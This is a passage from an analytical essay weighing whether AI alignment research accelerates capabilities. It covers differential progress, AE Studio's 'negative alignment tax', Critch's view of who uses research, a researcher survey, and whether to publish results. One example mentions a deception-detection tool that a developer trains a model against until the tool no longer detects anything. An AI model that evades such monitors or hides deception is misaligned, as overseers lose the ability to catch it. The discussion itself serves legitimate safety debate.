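| Brings the useful system forward more | Year 19 | Year 24 | 5 years |
| Brings only the dangerous system forward | Year 22 | Year 24 | 2 years |

Only the project that widens the gap leaves enough time. Speeding everything up equally doesn't help with this work, and it leaves researchers two fewer years for any serial work they could have begun today.

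Soares imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who wants to reach advanced systems soon and then pause to study them. He expects the time for study to be short whatever this researcher does, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries, publish them or fail to protect them from theft, and persuade themselves to continue. The researcher replies that far more people will work on alignment by then. Soares grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that more people can't make a 25-year task take five years.

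His position is less strict than Hendrycks's in that he approves of some theoretical research, such as agent foundations, even though it might advance capabilities. He thinks this research does more of the serial work, and that if it went well enough to help capabilities, it would also have taught researchers a lot about alignment. He also expects the people who do it to be careful about what they publish. A researcher who believes that time is short could therefore accept the risk of advancing capabilities for slow theoretical work, but not for work that a larger team could do later.

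### Looking for methods that developers will want

AE Studio gives nearly the opposite advice in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. It wants researchers and start-up founders to look for alignment methods that also raise performance, because it expects competition to make companies adopt them. It worries that a taboo on improving capabilities could leave the world with powerful AI and no alignment method that anybody uses. But it doesn't recommend capabilities work in general, and it acknowledges that people may present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

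The weakness of this argument is that a method can spread because it is useful even if it does little for safety. In an invented example, 95% of developers adopt a popular method that reduces the danger from their systems by 2%. Only 20% adopt an unpopular one, but it reduces the danger by 30%. If each developer's systems contribute equally to the total danger, the reductions are

0.95 × 2% = 1.9% for the popular method
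0.20 × 30% = 6% for the unpopular one

The unpopular method does three times as much good as the popular one. If the popular method also speeds up AI enough to raise the total danger by 3%, it does more harm than good, and that harm is likely to be larger the better the method sells.

The result changes if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. The unpopular method then achieves little, because four-fifths of developers don't use it. A method that everyone adopts would be far more valuable, as AE Studio hopes, but only if it could prevent the catastrophe, and a 2% reduction wouldn't be enough to do that.

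A popular method can also hide the problems it fails to solve. A commenter on AE Studio's post argued that RLHF does this by teaching models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. The models then look well aligned, and people worry less about the dangers they can't recognise. AE Studio replied that models trained this way are still much less willing to explain how to make anthrax or a bomb. Both points can be true, because RLHF may protect people from today's misuse and still make them too confident about more capable systems.

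Researchers could also try to improve the abilities AI systems would need to help with alignment, such as reasoning about concepts. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses this idea and raises the objection that the weaknesses holding AI back in alignment research also hold it back in capabilities research. An AI that could reason well about questions with no checkable answer would be better at philosophy, but companies would also want it for business strategy and designing the next AI.

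AE Studio's advice is therefore sound only for methods where researchers can show that the safety benefit is large and that developers can't keep the better performance while leaving out the safety. As discussed earlier, RLHF meets the second condition if alignment means following instructions, but not if it means refusing to do harm.

### Who uses the research

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that no area of technical research, including alignment, is good for humanity in itself. He thinks advances in safety and alignment almost always bring AGI closer. When researchers find a way to make an AI do what people want, companies use the method almost immediately to release products faster and to build better tools for their own developers.

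He gives three examples. An obedient AI will help its user write the code for an unsafe AGI. A truthful AI will answer the user's questions about how to build that AGI. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are making, so they can develop it more quickly.

But Critch doesn't conclude that researchers should avoid such work, because he doesn't think a shorter timeline is always worse. If AGI comes much later, for instance, so much computing power may be available that the AGI can improve very abruptly. (Christiano defended RLHF on similar grounds.) Critch was also quite happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 so quickly, because he thought it helped the public come to terms with what AI could do.

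He advises working out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. A tool that detects deception in a model could let a regulator stop a dangerous release. It could also let a company fix only the deception its customers have noticed and carry on, or let a careless developer train a model until the tool no longer detects anything. A benchmark comparison would give the same result in all three cases.

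Critch's "almost always" is probably too strong. He supports it with arguments about incentives and a few examples, but doesn't measure how often safety research speeds up AI or by how much. Plenty of papers have no noticeable effect on anything. Even if Critch is right about the direction of the effect, Christiano could reply that it is typically tiny.

Critch's advice is also hard to follow. Christiano began work on RLHF years before ChatGPT, and could hardly have predicted a race between Google and Microsoft. Critch admits he has no simple trick to offer. If researchers can't make good predictions, a fixed rule like Hendrycks's looks more attractive, even though it leaves out much of what Critch cares about.

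His argument is most useful when a researcher has some control over who gets the work. Someone who invents a better test for dangerous behaviour can show it to regulators and outside testers before giving it to developers who might train against it. An employee whose company will put any improvement straight into its next model has less control, and so more reason to worry about capability gains.

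### What alignment researchers think

In April 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that the questions included how far respondents agreed with these two statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
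- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents generally disagreed with both statements, but predicted that the alignment community as a whole would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. Berg and his co-authors say the actual answers leaned "fairly strongly" the other way.

They think alignment researchers believe capabilities research is already moving so fast that alignment work is unlikely to speed it up much. This is plausible, but the statements don't cover it. Someone might disagree with the statements for many other reasons, such as believing that the benefits of alignment research are worth a considerable speed-up in capabilities.

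The wording makes the results even harder to interpret. Two respondents told AE Studio they found these questions unclear, and a commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* called both statements extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can ever pursue both. Soares says he isn't against all alignment research that might advance capabilities, so even he would presumably disagree with the first statement. The survey therefore shows that few alignment researchers want a total ban, but not how many agree with Soares, Hendrycks or Christiano.

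A more useful survey could describe a project that solves a particular alignment problem and ask respondents how many weeks the project could bring AGI forward before they would refuse to do it. Their answers would give a rough value for the X in Christiano's formula.

AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one. A commenter on its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had given up partway through, complained that the survey was long and guessed that those who finished it were mostly junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Also, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. So most respondents were not outsiders, but they had chosen to take part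 and may not be typical of the field.

More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Many evidently want AI to slow down but still reject a ban on alignment work that might speed it up. These views are compatible if they think alignment research causes only a small part of the speed-up, or that its benefits outweigh the harm of faster AI development.

### Publishing or withholding results

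A researcher who goes ahead with a project can still limit its effect on capabilities by not publishing everything. Soares recommends caution to researchers in both unusual and mainstream areas. Unusual research is less likely to speed up AI but could do so by a lot, because nobody else may have the idea for years. Mainstream research is more likely to help, but somebody else would often have published the same idea within months. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by three years and a 30% chance of bringing it forward by one month have similar expected effects:

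0.01 × 1,095 days ≈ 11 days
0.30 × 30 days = 9 days

Withholding a result also delays its benefits. If other developers would have used a method to make their models safer, keeping it secret for two years leaves those models less safe during that time. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, which is a serious problem in a field where a method may only appear to work. The case for withholding is strongest when a result would help capabilities a lot and few people need it for safety.

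Researchers can also publish the part that matters for safety and leave out the rest. They might describe a dangerous behaviour and how to test for it without releasing the training method that made the model more capable. This works only if the two parts can be separated. RLHF, for example, would have been hard to explain to alignment researchers without also explaining it to everyone else who trained language models.

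Christiano thought critics of RLHF should object less to the research and more to the way companies promoted it. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free to the public, which created enormous excitement about AI. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without publicizing it, though it believed a public demonstration would help it raise money. If most of the acceleration came from the publicity, a company could have done the alignment research without most of the harm.

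That kind of restraint is hard to sustain when the research has commercial value. Anthropic's silence didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, and Anthropic later became a leading seller of AI models. A researcher who relies on an employer to hold back a useful method is predicting that the employer will keep doing so under pressure from competitors.

The choice is becoming harder as alignment research produces more general tools. For example, Anthropic published the code for its automated alignment researchers, and other developers could adapt it for capabilities research. Hendrycks would ask whether the code makes general capability gains easier, Soares would ask whether it contributes to the alignment work that can't be hurried, and Critch would be concerned about who downloads it.
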